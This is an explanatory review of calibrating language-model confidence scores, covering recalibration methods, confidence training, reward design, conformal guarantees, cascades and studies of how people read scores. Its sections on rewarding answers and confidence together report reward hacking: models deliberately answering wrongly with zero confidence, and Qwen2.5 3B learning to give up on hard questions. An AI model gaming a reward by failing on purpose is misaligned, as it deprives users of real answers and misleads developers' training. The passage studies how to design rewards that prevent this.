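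Temperature scaling with *T* = 2 changes a score of 0.95 to 0.81 and a score of 0.60 to 0.55. Platt scaling with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = −1 changes the same two original scores to 0.62 and 0.31. Platt scaling uses the same line that the calibration slope test fits, so a developer who has run that test already has the correction.

Histogram binning sorts the scores into groups and replaces each score with the share of true cases in its group. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down as the score rises. The usual algorithm starts with the share of true cases at each score and merges neighboring scores when the higher score has the lower share. If 6 of 10 answers scored 80 are right but only 5 of 10 answers scored 85 are, it gives both scores 0.55. As *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) explains, isotonic regression can correct any distortion that preserves the order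 of the scores, but it overfits more easily than Platt scaling.

| Method | What the developer fits | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One number | None |
| Platt scaling | Two numbers | None if *a* is positive |
| Histogram binning | One share per group | Creates ties and can reverse the order of groups |
| Isotonic regression | A series of rising steps | Creates ties |

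### What a correction can't repair

Correcting scores with a strictly increasing function *g* preserves their order, since *g*(*s*ᵢ) > *g*(*s*ⱼ) exactly when *s*ᵢ > *s*ⱼ. AUROC depends only on this order, so it stays the same. Any threshold on the corrected scores accepts the same answers as some threshold on the raw ones, so a clinic that accepts half of a model's answers will get the same errors either way.

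*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* shows that corrected scores can have a low ECE and still be of little use for telling right answers from wrong ones. It fitted corrections for 11 small models, using 200 labelled questions per task. On science questions, Platt scaling lowered the ECE of Qwen2.5 0.5B from 0.497 to 0.022, but the AUROC was 0.522. The model was right about a third of the time, and its corrected scores can have given little information about any question beyond that average.

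Temperature scaling also can't move a score from above 0.5 to below it, because dividing the log-odds by *T* doesn't change their sign. If all of a model's scores are above 0.5 and its accuracy is below 0.5, temperature scaling can't bring its ECE below 0.5 minus the accuracy. Qwen2.5 0.5B was right on 22.4% of TruthfulQA questions, so its minimum ECE with temperature scaling was 0.276. The best temperature gave an ECE of 0.283, while Platt scaling gave 0.060 because *b* can lower every score. Eight of the 22 combinations of model and task ended up within a percentage point of their minimum with temperature scaling. The forecasts for the open conjectures were all at least 0.50 and the success rate was 0.103, so no temperature could bring their ECE below 0.397.

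Clustered scores also limit every method, because equal scores must all get the same correction. In Dai and Wang's study, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a score of 100 to about two thirds of its answers, and 79% of those were right. The best possible correction replaces 100 with 79. The new score is better calibrated, but the user still can't tell which of those answers are wrong. Isotonic regression can make the clustering worse. In the small-model study, it reduced an average of 20 distinct scores to about five, and sometimes to one, which leaves few places to set a threshold.

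Platt scaling preserves the order of the scores only if the fitted *a* is positive. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, one of 15 fitted values was −0.30, which reverses the ranking. That model got 94% of the problems right, so the fit depended on few errors. A developer should check the sign before using the correction.

### How many labelled cases a correction needs

*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) measured how many labelled cases each method needed to correct Laya, a decision model. The developer fits a separate correction for each type of question, such as choice questions with eleven or more options. To bring the average ECE below 65% of its original level, temperature scaling needed 10 cases per question type, Platt scaling 20, histogram binning 40 and isotonic regression 80.

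Temperature scaling needs the fewest labels, but Platt scaling calibrates better when more are available. Temperature scaling had an average ECE of 0.089 with 10 cases per type and 0.078 with 320. Platt scaling overtook it at 40 cases per type and reached 0.046 with 320. Small samples also make the fitted parameters less stable. The temperature varied by 3% between samples for a large group, but by 29% for a group of 25 cases.

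With plenty of data, the choice among the more flexible methods matters less. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found that replacing Platt scaling with histogram binning or isotonic regression changed the ECE by only 0.01 to 0.03, and that temperature scaling was generally ineffective.

The number of errors in the sample can matter more than its size. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* found that 50 labelled answers helped a great deal on mathematics problems, but that easier problem sets needed more. If a model is right 97% of the time, 50 answers contain one or two errors, which is too few to show how the error rate varies with the score. The paper suggests sampling more of the wrong answers. A developer who does this has to weight the cases back to their real proportions, or the correction will make every score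 too low.

The labels also have to be right. In the version of TruthfulQA that the small-model study started from, the correct option came first in all 817 questions. A model that always chose the first option would have got every question right, and a correction fitted to its answers would have raised its scores. After the options were shuffled, always choosing the first one was right 24.8% of the time.

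### When the cases change

The same model can need different corrections for different tasks. The best temperature for Qwen2.5 7B was 0.97 on science questions and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, so a stated score of 0.95 should stay at 0.95 on the science questions but drop to 0.58 on TruthfulQA.

Sometimes only the frequency of the outcome changes. Suppose a hospital fits a correction on a ward where 20% of patients are readmitted, then uses it in a clinic where 5% are. If the patients who return have the same spread of scores in both places, and so do those who don't, every score's log-odds shift by the same amount. Writing π for the old frequency and π′ for the new one,

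$$\text{logit}(s') = \text{logit}(s) + \text{logit}(\pi') - \text{logit}(\pi).$$

A risk of 0.50 on the ward becomes 0.17 in the clinic. In Platt scaling, only *b* changes, and the developer needs only the clinic's readmission rate. If the clinic's letters are also shorter or describe different illnesses, the spread of scores probably changes too, and the developer has to refit the whole correction.

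A correction fitted to one model can make another model's calibration much worse. When *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* applied Qwen3 4B's isotonic correction to Llama 3.1 8B on the same school mathematics problems, Llama's ECE rose from 0.166 to 0.624. Both models' token scores averaged close to 1, but Qwen's were closer, so the correction probably mapped Llama's slightly lower scores to low probabilities of being correct.

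### Training a model to state its confidence

According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but the ordinary training that turns them into assistants tends to harm their calibration, even when it improves their accuracy. The paper attributes part of this harm to benchmarks that give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing can only help.

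ConfTuner, the method by Li and colleagues mentioned earlier, adds a training step aimed at the stated score. The model answers a question and then writes "Confidence:". At that point, the developer reads the logits of the tokens 0 to *N*, where *N* is usually 100, and applies the softmax function to those tokens alone. This gives a probability *q*ᵢ that the model will state the number *i*. Write *c*ᵢ = *i*/*N* for the confidence that this number stands for, so that 80 stands for 0.80. If *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

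$$\text{loss} = \sum_i q_i\,(c_i - y)^2.$$

This is the Brier score the model can expect, given that it picks its number at random with these probabilities. Let η be the true probability that the answer is right. By the same algebra as for the ordinary Brier score, the average loss is

$$\sum_i q_i\,(c_i - \eta)^2 + \eta(1-\eta).$$

This is smallest when the model puts all the probability on the number closest to η, so if η is 0.667, the model should always write 67. Li and colleagues prove this, so the loss is a proper scoring rule for written numbers. The developer only has to mark each answer right or wrong, without estimating η.

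Their proof identifies the best possible result but doesn't guarantee that training reaches it. They trained three models on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. These are the ECEs before and after training:

| Model | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | School mathematics | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.190 → 0.039 | 0.190 → 0.128 | 0.377 → 0.196 |
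| Ministral 8B | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.372 → 0.174 | 0.293 → 0.213 | 0.575 → 0.272 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.430 → 0.355 | 0.131 → 0.130 | 0.479 → 0.348 |

The same loss nearly removed Llama's error on the training task but left Qwen with two thirds of its error. All three models improved less on mathematics and TruthfulQA than Llama did on HotpotQA.

### Rewarding answers and scores together

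ConfTuner's loss grades the model's confidence in an answer it has already given, so the model has no incentive to change the answer. Reinforcement learning can reward the answer and the confidence score together, which can let a model get a higher reward by giving a worse answer.

Suppose the reward is only the Brier penalty, −(*s* − *y*)², and the model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly. If it tries its best and states 0.5, it gets −0.25 whether or not it is right. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and states 0, it gets 0. The reward is therefore higher for a useless answer, even though the penalty is a proper scoring rule and the model's score of 0 is perfectly calibrated.

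Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add 1 to the reward for a correct answer:

$$R = y - (s - y)^2.$$

If the model is right with probability *p* and states *p*, its expected reward is

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2.$$

The model with a 50% chance of being right now earns 0.25 on average for trying and still gets 0 for failing on purpose. The average reward, *p*², rises with *p*, so the answer most likely to be right is always the best choice. Damani and colleagues prove that their reward favors both the best answer and an honest score.

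The logarithmic penalty, another proper scoring rule, doesn't work in the same way, because a model can get a higher reward by failing on purpose. If the model has a 50% chance of being right and reports that chance as its score, its expected reward is 0.5 + ln 0.5, or −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with a score near 0 gets a reward near 0. The penalty for confident mistakes has no upper limit, so a bonus of 1 for a correct answer can't always make up for it.

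Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, from some of which they had removed one or both of the passages needed for the answer. They compared their reward with the usual one, which counts only correctness:

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual reward, same task | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| With the Brier term, same task | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
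| Usual reward, six other tasks | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| With the Brier term, six other tasks | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The first row is consistent with a model that gives almost every answer a confidence score near 1. Recalibration would have replaced those scores with about 0.63, which would have removed the ECE but left the AUROC at 0.50. Training raised the AUROC to 0.69. The practical gain from training is smaller than the fall in ECE suggests, because a constant score of 0.63 would have had a Brier score of 0.23, compared with 0.21 after training.

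On the training task, the average token probability of the usual model's answers was an alternative that took less compute. Its AUROC was 0.72, and recalibration might have largely removed its ECE of 0.36. On the other six tasks, its AUROC was only 0.60, so training had a clearer advantage.

### Whether models game the reward

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, set out general conditions for a reward that a model can't game. Let *f*(*c*) be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence *c*, and *g*(*c*) the reward for a wrong one. Higher confidence must increase *f* and decrease *g*. Stating the true probability must give the best expected reward, and that best reward must rise as the probability of being right rises. The Brier penalty alone fails the last condition. So does a correctness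 reward combined with twice the Brier penalty, whose best expected reward is

$$p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p - 1).$$

This is negative whenever *p* is below one half, so the model does better by failing those questions on purpose. With the logarithmic penalty, the same is true when *p* is below about 0.65.

Tan and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5 3B with different rewards to see whether this happens in practice. These are its accuracies on HotpotQA questions with two passages removed at random, grouped by difficulty:

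| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The model learned to give up on hard questions first, as the theory predicts. Some of its replies were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On a set of advanced mathematics problems, both the double Brier penalty and the logarithmic penalty reduced accuracy to almost zero.

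But a model doesn't always learn to cheat when the reward gives it an incentive to. On the hard problems in BigMath, another mathematics set, the double penalty should have favored giving up because the model was right only about a third of the time, but its accuracy fell only from 32.3% to 31.9%. Rewards that meet all the conditions didn't always preserve accuracy either. One such reward, designed to penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, cut accuracy on the easy advanced problems from 53.1% to 33.1%. A developer therefore has to track accuracy during training, separately for easy and hard questions, regardless of the reward's theoretical properties.

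One way to reduce the risk is to train accuracy separately. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to diagnose abdominal diseases and state its confidence from 0 to 10. It trained the confidence with a logarithmic reward, which by itself would favor wrong diagnoses given with low confidence, but alternated this with stages that taught the model the correct diagnosis directly. Outcome risk scores such as TRIAGE's avoid the problem, because a model can't influence whether the patient dies.

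### Penalties for wrong answers

A different approach lets the model decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), propose that tests state a confidence target *t* in their instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With a target of 0.75 a mistake costs 3 points, and with 0.9 it costs 9. A model that is right with probability *p* expects

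$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when *p* is above *t*. A model with an 80% chance should therefore answer at a target of 0.75, where it expects 0.2 points, and decline at 0.9, where it expects to lose a point. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration: the model doesn't have to state a number, but should answer only when it is confident enough for the target.

This scheme turns out to be closely related to the Brier reward. Imagine that a model states a confidence *c* once, and then takes the test at every possible target, answering whenever *t* is below *c*. If each target has a weight *w*(*t*), its total rewards for a right and a wrong answer are

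$$f(c) = \int_0^c w(t)\,dt, \qquad g(c) = -\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt.$$

With *w*(*t*) = 2(1 − *t*), these equal 1 − (1 − *c*)² and −*c*², the reward that Damani and colleagues use. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward meeting a slightly weaker form of their conditions is a weighted average of this kind, apart from fixed amounts added for right and wrong answers. A developer can therefore choose the weights according to which targets matter. For example, a hospital that would act only on scores above 0.9 could put more weight on that range.

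Training on the targets directly is harder. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, gave Qwen3 4B a random target in each prompt and rewarded it by Kalai and colleagues' rule. How often the model declined hardly changed with the target, and it declined too often even at a target of 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty. They had more success training the model to state a confidence, with a reward averaged over all the targets, and letting code decide whether to give the answer. Compared with answering every question, declining this way on difficult mathematics problems improved the small model's ratio of right to wrong answers by more than it improved GPT-5's, but a weak model has more wrong answers to withhold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) has since proposed a method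 for training models to follow a target in the prompt, without a separate rule for turning confidence into decisions.

### What a model learns from such training

A model that learns to predict its own accuracy might learn to recognize its mistakes, or it might learn only how strongly it favors an answer, which would not help it recognize a mistake it makes every time. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, 2026) distinguished between these possibilities in ten small open models.

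They used multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic, and defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the correct option. Its consistency measures how concentrated its probabilities were, whichever option they favored. If *pⱼ* is the probability of option *j* out of *M*, then

$$\text{consistency} = 1 + \frac{\sum_j p_j \ln p_j}{\ln M}.$$

Consistency is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. A model that gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others has a consistency of 0.88. If the favored option is wrong, the model's accuracy is 0.01.

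They then trained a copy of each model, with a small predictor on its activations, to estimate the original's accuracy before the original answered. The training data contained no questions on the test topics. Before training, the models' stated scores barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the predictor's scores had a correlation of 0.73, although part of the gain may come from reading the score from a predictor instead of the model's text.

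The predictor learned different things on different subjects. These are the correlations for Qwen3.5 9B:

| Trained and tested on | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |

The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, while the medical test questions came from separate specialties such as ophthalmology. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their scores also followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Across all subjects, the less a test question resembled the training questions, the more its score reflected consistency.

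On unfamiliar subjects, the scores were therefore worst for the errors that matter most. In the medical test, the Qwen model never estimated its accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although it chose the same wrong option nearly every time on many questions. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model has access only to its own beliefs, not to the truth, and may be unable to tell a firmly held false belief from a true one. This may also be why TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, remained difficult for the models trained with ConfTuner.

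A score that measures consistency is still useful because it provides much of the information in an agreement score without repeated sampling. But a developer who wants it to reveal confident mistakes in discharge letters should include such letters in the training data. The experiment covered only multiple-choice questions that the models answered without reasoning, so larger models that reason first may learn something else.

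### Teaching a model its own success rate

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to train a model to state a single confidence score that reflects the information from repeated sampling. Gemma 3 4B answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. The number of correct answers to a question set the confidence the model was trained to state for it, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli registered the method and the criteria for success before the test.

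The registered method failed. The stated scores' AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and the model's accuracy on new questions fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. To avoid training the model on wrong answers, the method kept only questions on which the model's most common answer was right. Most of the 1,107 remaining questions had a target of 95%, and the model learned to write 95% for every question.

In a further experiment that was not registered, Cacioli used all 2,000 questions. The AUROC rose to 0.774, though accuracy still fell by 7.5 points. A control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at an AUROC of 0.501. So low-confidence examples seem essential, but the result comes from one small model and one training run.

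The new scores were also nearly all 5% or 95%, because the model had got 85% of the training questions either always right or always wrong. Answers scored 95% were right 77% of the time, and those scored 5% were right 22% of the time. Recalibration could change the two scores to 77% and 22%, but couldn't produce any scores in between. More generally, *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) found that combining training with recalibration often worked better than recalibration alone.

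The targets counted correct answers, which requires an answer key, although Cacioli describes the method as compressing the model's agreement with itself. These targets gave a mistake repeated ten times the lowest confidence, whereas a true agreement score would give it the highest. The paper's AUROC of 0.999 for the ten samples also comes from counting correct answers, so it doesn't show how well an agreement score would do in use.

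### Practice in the prompt

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *REHEARSE*, try to improve stated scores without changing the model. The model first plays a game of 50 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, stating a confidence *c* with each answer. With *k* options, it earns

$$\log_2(kc) \text{ if right}, \qquad \log_2\!\left(\frac{k(1-c)}{k-1}\right) \text{ if wrong}.$$

A guess among *k* options with an honest confidence of 1/*k* scores zero whether it is right or wrong. The game multiplies these scores by 30, so with four options, a confidence of 90% earns 55 points for a right answer and loses 87 for a wrong one. At 99%, a right answer earns 60 points and a wrong one loses 187.

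A record of all 50 rounds then goes in front of every new question. It lists the model's answers, confidences and points, and states whether the model has been overconfident so far. The prompt also tells the model to think step by step. Fang and colleagues tested four models on academic questions, trivia and school mathematics:

| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.641 |
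| With the practice record | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.658 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.692 |
| With both | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.677 |

Most of the improvement came from reasoning, which raised accuracy towards the models' high confidence. The practice record lowered the ECE by a further 0.036 but also slightly lowered the AUROC. For o3-mini and gpt-oss-20b, which already reason before they answer, the instruction to think step by step made calibration slightly worse, and the practice record made it better.

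Fang and colleagues say the method needs no labelled calibration set, but the game uses 50 questions with known answers. A developer with 50 labelled answers from the intended task could instead fit Platt scaling, which adds nothing to the prompt and can't change the answers. Fang and colleagues don't compare their method with Platt scaling.

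## Setting thresholds, handing cases on and showing scores to people

People usually act on a score by comparing it with a cut-off. Suppose a hospital pays 5 to have a pharmacist review a discharge letter, and an unnoticed medication error costs 100. If a letter has a risk *s* of containing such an error, leaving it unreviewed costs 100*s* on average. If the pharmacist always catches the error, reviewing the letter costs 5, so review is cheaper when the risk exceeds 0.05.

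Pharmacists also miss things. If a review costs $C_r$, a missed error costs $C_h$ and reviewers catch a share *e* of the errors, a review is worthwhile when

$$s > \frac{C_r}{e\,C_h}.$$

With a pharmacist who catches 80% of errors, the threshold rises from 0.05 to 0.0625.

Suppose the scores are miscalibrated. A letter scored 0.04 goes unreviewed, but if its true risk is 0.08, the expected loss is 8, when a perfect review would have cost 5. A letter scored 0.06 with a true risk of 0.02 wastes the pharmacist's time, because the review costs 5 and prevents an expected loss of only 2. A letter scored 0.40 with a true risk of 0.70 gets a review either way, so the error does no harm. Calibration therefore matters most near the threshold, and a low average calibration error over the whole scale can hide a large error there.

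For a confidence score *s*, the risk of error is 1 − *s*, so with the same costs, the threshold for accepting an answer is 0.95. In Dai and Wang's study, 85% of GPT-5.2's answers with a score of 95 were right, so accepting them would cost 15 per answer on average.

This calculation doesn't work for ratings, because a rating of 4 out of 5 isn't a probability, even if a developer stores it as 0.8. The developer first has to count outcomes at each rating. If harm followed 6 of 300 past cases rated 2 and 14 of 200 rated 3, the frequencies are 2% and 7%, and reviews should start at a rating of 3. Some ratings describe how bad an error would be, not how likely it is, and those should be used to estimate the cost of an error. A 2% risk of an error that would cost 1,000 has an expected loss of 20, which justifies a review.

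### Deferral and the risk–coverage curve

Deferral means passing a case to a person or another system because its score is too uncertain. The share of cases that the system keeps is its coverage. In this context, "risk" means the error rate among the cases it keeps. A risk–coverage curve shows how that error rate changes as the system keeps more cases. Here is an invented example with 1,000 answers, using the costs above and assuming that reviewers catch every error:

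| Accept answers scored | Coverage | Wrong answers accepted | Error rate among accepted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 40% | 4 | 1% | 3,400 |
| 0.90 or more | 70% | 21 | 3% | 3,600 |
| 0.80 or more | 90% | 54 | 6% | 5,900 |
| Any score | 100% | 100 | 10% | 10,000 |

Of these cut-offs, 0.95 has the lowest cost, as the formula predicts. Lowering it to 0.90 adds 300 answers with 17 errors (5.7%), slightly above the 5% break-even rate for review.

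If the scores contained no information about correctness, the error rate would be about 10% at every coverage. As with AUROC, recalibration that preserves the order of the scores can't improve the curve, but it can help a developer find the right point on it.

In practice, deferring more decisions may lower the error rate only slowly. The decision model gpt-6-luna gave high confidence to 65% of its decisions, and 23% of those were wrong. The published figures imply an overall error rate of roughly 32%, so deferring the other 35% of decisions would lower the error rate on the rest by only about nine points.

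### Cascades

A cascade passes uncertain cases from one model to another. Developers usually put a cheap model first and an expensive one last. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues instead took the three most accurate decision models for each type of error and put the best one first. It passed a fixed share of its least confident items to the second model, which could pass some of those to the third.

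Handing hard cases to weaker models seems backwards. But when the best model is nearly guessing, a weaker model that makes different mistakes can do better. These are the changes in balanced accuracy, in percentage points:

| Error in the answer | Gain over the best single model, best settings | Gain with settings chosen on other items | Difference from gpt-6-sol, settings chosen on other items |
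|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts known facts | +3.3 | +2.8 | +0.1 |
| Contains invented or unverifiable claims | +1.9 | +1.7 | +2.3 |
| Conflicts with the source document | +1.9 | +1.6 | +1.6 |
| Contradicts itself | 0.0 | 0.0 | −3.9 |
| Breaks instructions | +0.7 | +0.4 | −7.4 |

The gains of 1.9 to 3.3 points are somewhat overstated, because Liu and colleagues picked the best of 36 settings on the same items they used to measure the gains. When they chose the settings on four fifths of the items and tested them on the rest, the gains on the first three error types shrank a little but remained statistically significant. The differences between the cascade and gpt-6-sol on those types were no longer significant. The cascade still matched gpt-6-sol, and it cost only 1% to 3% as much because its first model decided 70% to 80% of the items alone.

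For answers that contradict themselves, the cascade worked best when it handed no cases on. The decision models tended to make the same mistakes on these answers, so consulting another one added little. A majority vote of the three models did worse than the cascade on every error type, because two weaker models could outvote the best one even when its confidence was high.

### Guaranteeing an error rate

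Some developers would rather promise a limit on errors than put a price on them. Conformal methods use labelled cases to choose a cut-off that keeps the error rate below a chosen level. One of them, conformal risk control, dates from work by Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2024. For a system that can either give an answer or withhold it, the steps are:

1. Choose a limit α on the share of cases in which the system gives a wrong answer, such as 0.03.
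2. Collect *n* labelled cases that resemble future ones and played no part in building the system.
3. For each possible cut-off λ, count the wrong answers with scores of λ or higher. Call this number *k*(λ).
4. Choose the lowest cut-off that satisfies

$$\frac{k(\lambda)+1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

5. Give new answers that reach the cut-off, and withhold or pass on the rest.

With the 1,000 answers in the invented example, a cut-off of 0.90 gives 22/1,001, or 0.022, which is within the limit. A cut-off of 0.80 gives 0.055, which exceeds it. Of the cut-offs in that table, the developer would choose 0.90.

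The added 1 allows for a wrong answer on the new case. If the *n* + 1 cases are in random order, each is equally likely to be the new one. So if the system gives wrong answers on at most a share α of them, the chance that it gives a wrong answer on the new one is at most α.

If the labelled cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the probability that the system gives a wrong answer to the new case is at most α.

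This guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because the limit applies to all cases, including those where the system withholds its answer. With 70% coverage, a 3% limit allows an error rate of up to 4.3% among the answers that users see. The probability is also an average over new cases, so the error rate can be 1% for one group of patients and 8% for another. It is averaged over the labelled samples that the developer might have drawn as well, so an unlucky sample can produce a cut-off that is too low. A related method, Learn then Test, reduces this last risk by choosing a cut-off that meets the limit with a stated probability, such as 95%, over the possible samples.

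The guarantee also no longer holds if the developer changes the model or the prompt, or if new cases stop resembling the old ones. For example, the thresholds chosen on science questions failed on TruthfulQA.

A guarantee can also require withholding many answers. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a minimum. If a share μ of a model's answers is wrong and the limit on the error rate among the answers it gives is α, the system must withhold at least

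$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

of its answers. With 30% wrong answers and a limit of 5%, that is 26%, even if the scores pick out the errors perfectly. Real scores don't, so the system has to withhold more. Kotte also found that thresholds set by rules of thumb missed their targets in 7.5% to 12.5% of the settings tested.

*IntroConformal* (2026) applied conformal risk control to models that answer questions about images. In its main results, the guaranteed limit on the error rate was 17%, and the measured rate stayed below it for every task and model. Stricter limits meant withholding more responses. One of the paper's two scores often met the limit only by withholding many responses, while the other withheld far fewer. *CORA* (2026) uses the same approach for agents that operate a phone, but limits the rate of harmful actions instead of wrong answers.

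### What people read into an answer

Handing a case to a person helps only if that person can tell which answers to doubt. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 301 people, using GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. In the first experiment, participants read a question, the model's answer and its usual explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. They did not see the model's confidence, which the researchers computed from token probabilities.

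The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, but much of this information did not reach the participants. Their own judgments had an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.60, and they generally thought the models more accurate than they were. The models are old, but the experiment is mainly about how people read explanations.

In a second experiment, the explanations varied in length and began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People were more confident when the opening expressed more certainty and when the explanation was longer. But longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and the statement of certainty.

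Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This is another reason to have code choose the wording based on the score.

But recognizing a doubtful answer did not help people find the right one. Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and their choices were no more accurate when the wording matched the model's confidence. When they overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A warning is more useful to someone who can look up the answer or ask an expert.

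### Overall accuracy or a score for each case

Many products come with one accuracy figure for the whole system. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared this with information about individual cases. In the study, 272 people judged whether someone earned more than 80,000 dollars, based on facts such as age, education and working hours. Four of the five groups also saw predictions from a conventional classifier, which was right on 32 of the 40 cases. Everyone learned the correct answer after each case.

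One group also saw the classifier's confidence in each prediction. Another saw its accuracy for similar people, which the researchers calculated by grouping past cases according to where the classifier tended to fail.

| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No prediction | 78.0% |
| Prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence for each case | 82.5% |
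| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without a prediction, and only they beat the classifier's 80% accuracy. Stating the overall accuracy made people follow the classifier more often, but it gives them no way to know when to stop following it.

Showing people confidence scores or accuracy on similar cases helped them avoid following wrong predictions when those figures were low, but misled them when the figures were high. Behzad and colleagues chose the eight errors so that both figures were low for four and high for the other four. Compared with showing the prediction alone, low confidence scores reduced the odds that people followed a wrong prediction by about 40%, and low similar-case accuracy reduced them by 45%. High confidence scores made the odds 2.8 times as high, and high similar-case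 accuracy made them 1.9 times as high. Showing these figures is therefore more useful when fewer errors have high scores.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), a paper for doctors, uses this study to recommend showing the AI's performance on similar cases, which it calls especially valuable when the AI is confident but wrong. The study's results don't support preferring this to a confidence score, which led to a slightly higher average. People who saw similar-case accuracy also followed confident errors more often than people who saw only the prediction, though less often than people who saw confidence scores. The participants were members of the public judging incomes, not doctors judging patients.

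### Whether people learn to correct a score

People might learn from experience that a model is right only 80% of the time when it reports 95% confidence. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people. In each of 50 rounds, participants saw an AI's answer about which color of dots was most common, along with its confidence, and judged whether the answer was right. The colors were equally common, so the confidence was the only useful clue. After each judgment, participants were immediately told whether it was correct.

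| The AI's confidence | Correct judgments, first 10 rounds | Correct judgments, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People corrected for scores that were too high about as well as for scores that were too low. The reversed scale was much harder, and 44% of the people given it never learned to use it.

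The conditions were unusually favorable, because the scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer would have been correct 97% of the time. In practice, a pharmacist may wait weeks to discover that an accepted answer was wrong, or never find out. What readers learn about the scores also becomes out of date when a provider's update changes them.

The best calibrated score may not be the best one to show people. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), people learned to state their own confidence more accurately from a model whose probabilities were too cautious than from a recalibrated version. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* improved people's decisions by adjusting calibrated scores according to prospect theory, which describes how people misjudge probabilities. A developer who adjusts the displayed score should still use the calibrated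 one for the program's thresholds.

### Whether explanations and citations help

An explanation improves reliance only if people accept more right answers without also accepting more wrong ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional assistant. Half the answers were wrong, and each came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

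| Shown with the answer | People who agreed with right answers | People who agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. When an explanation contradicted itself, for instance by giving population figures that didn't support its conclusion, agreement with the wrong answer was 69.7%, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. Software that removes such contradictions without correcting the answer would remove a useful warning.

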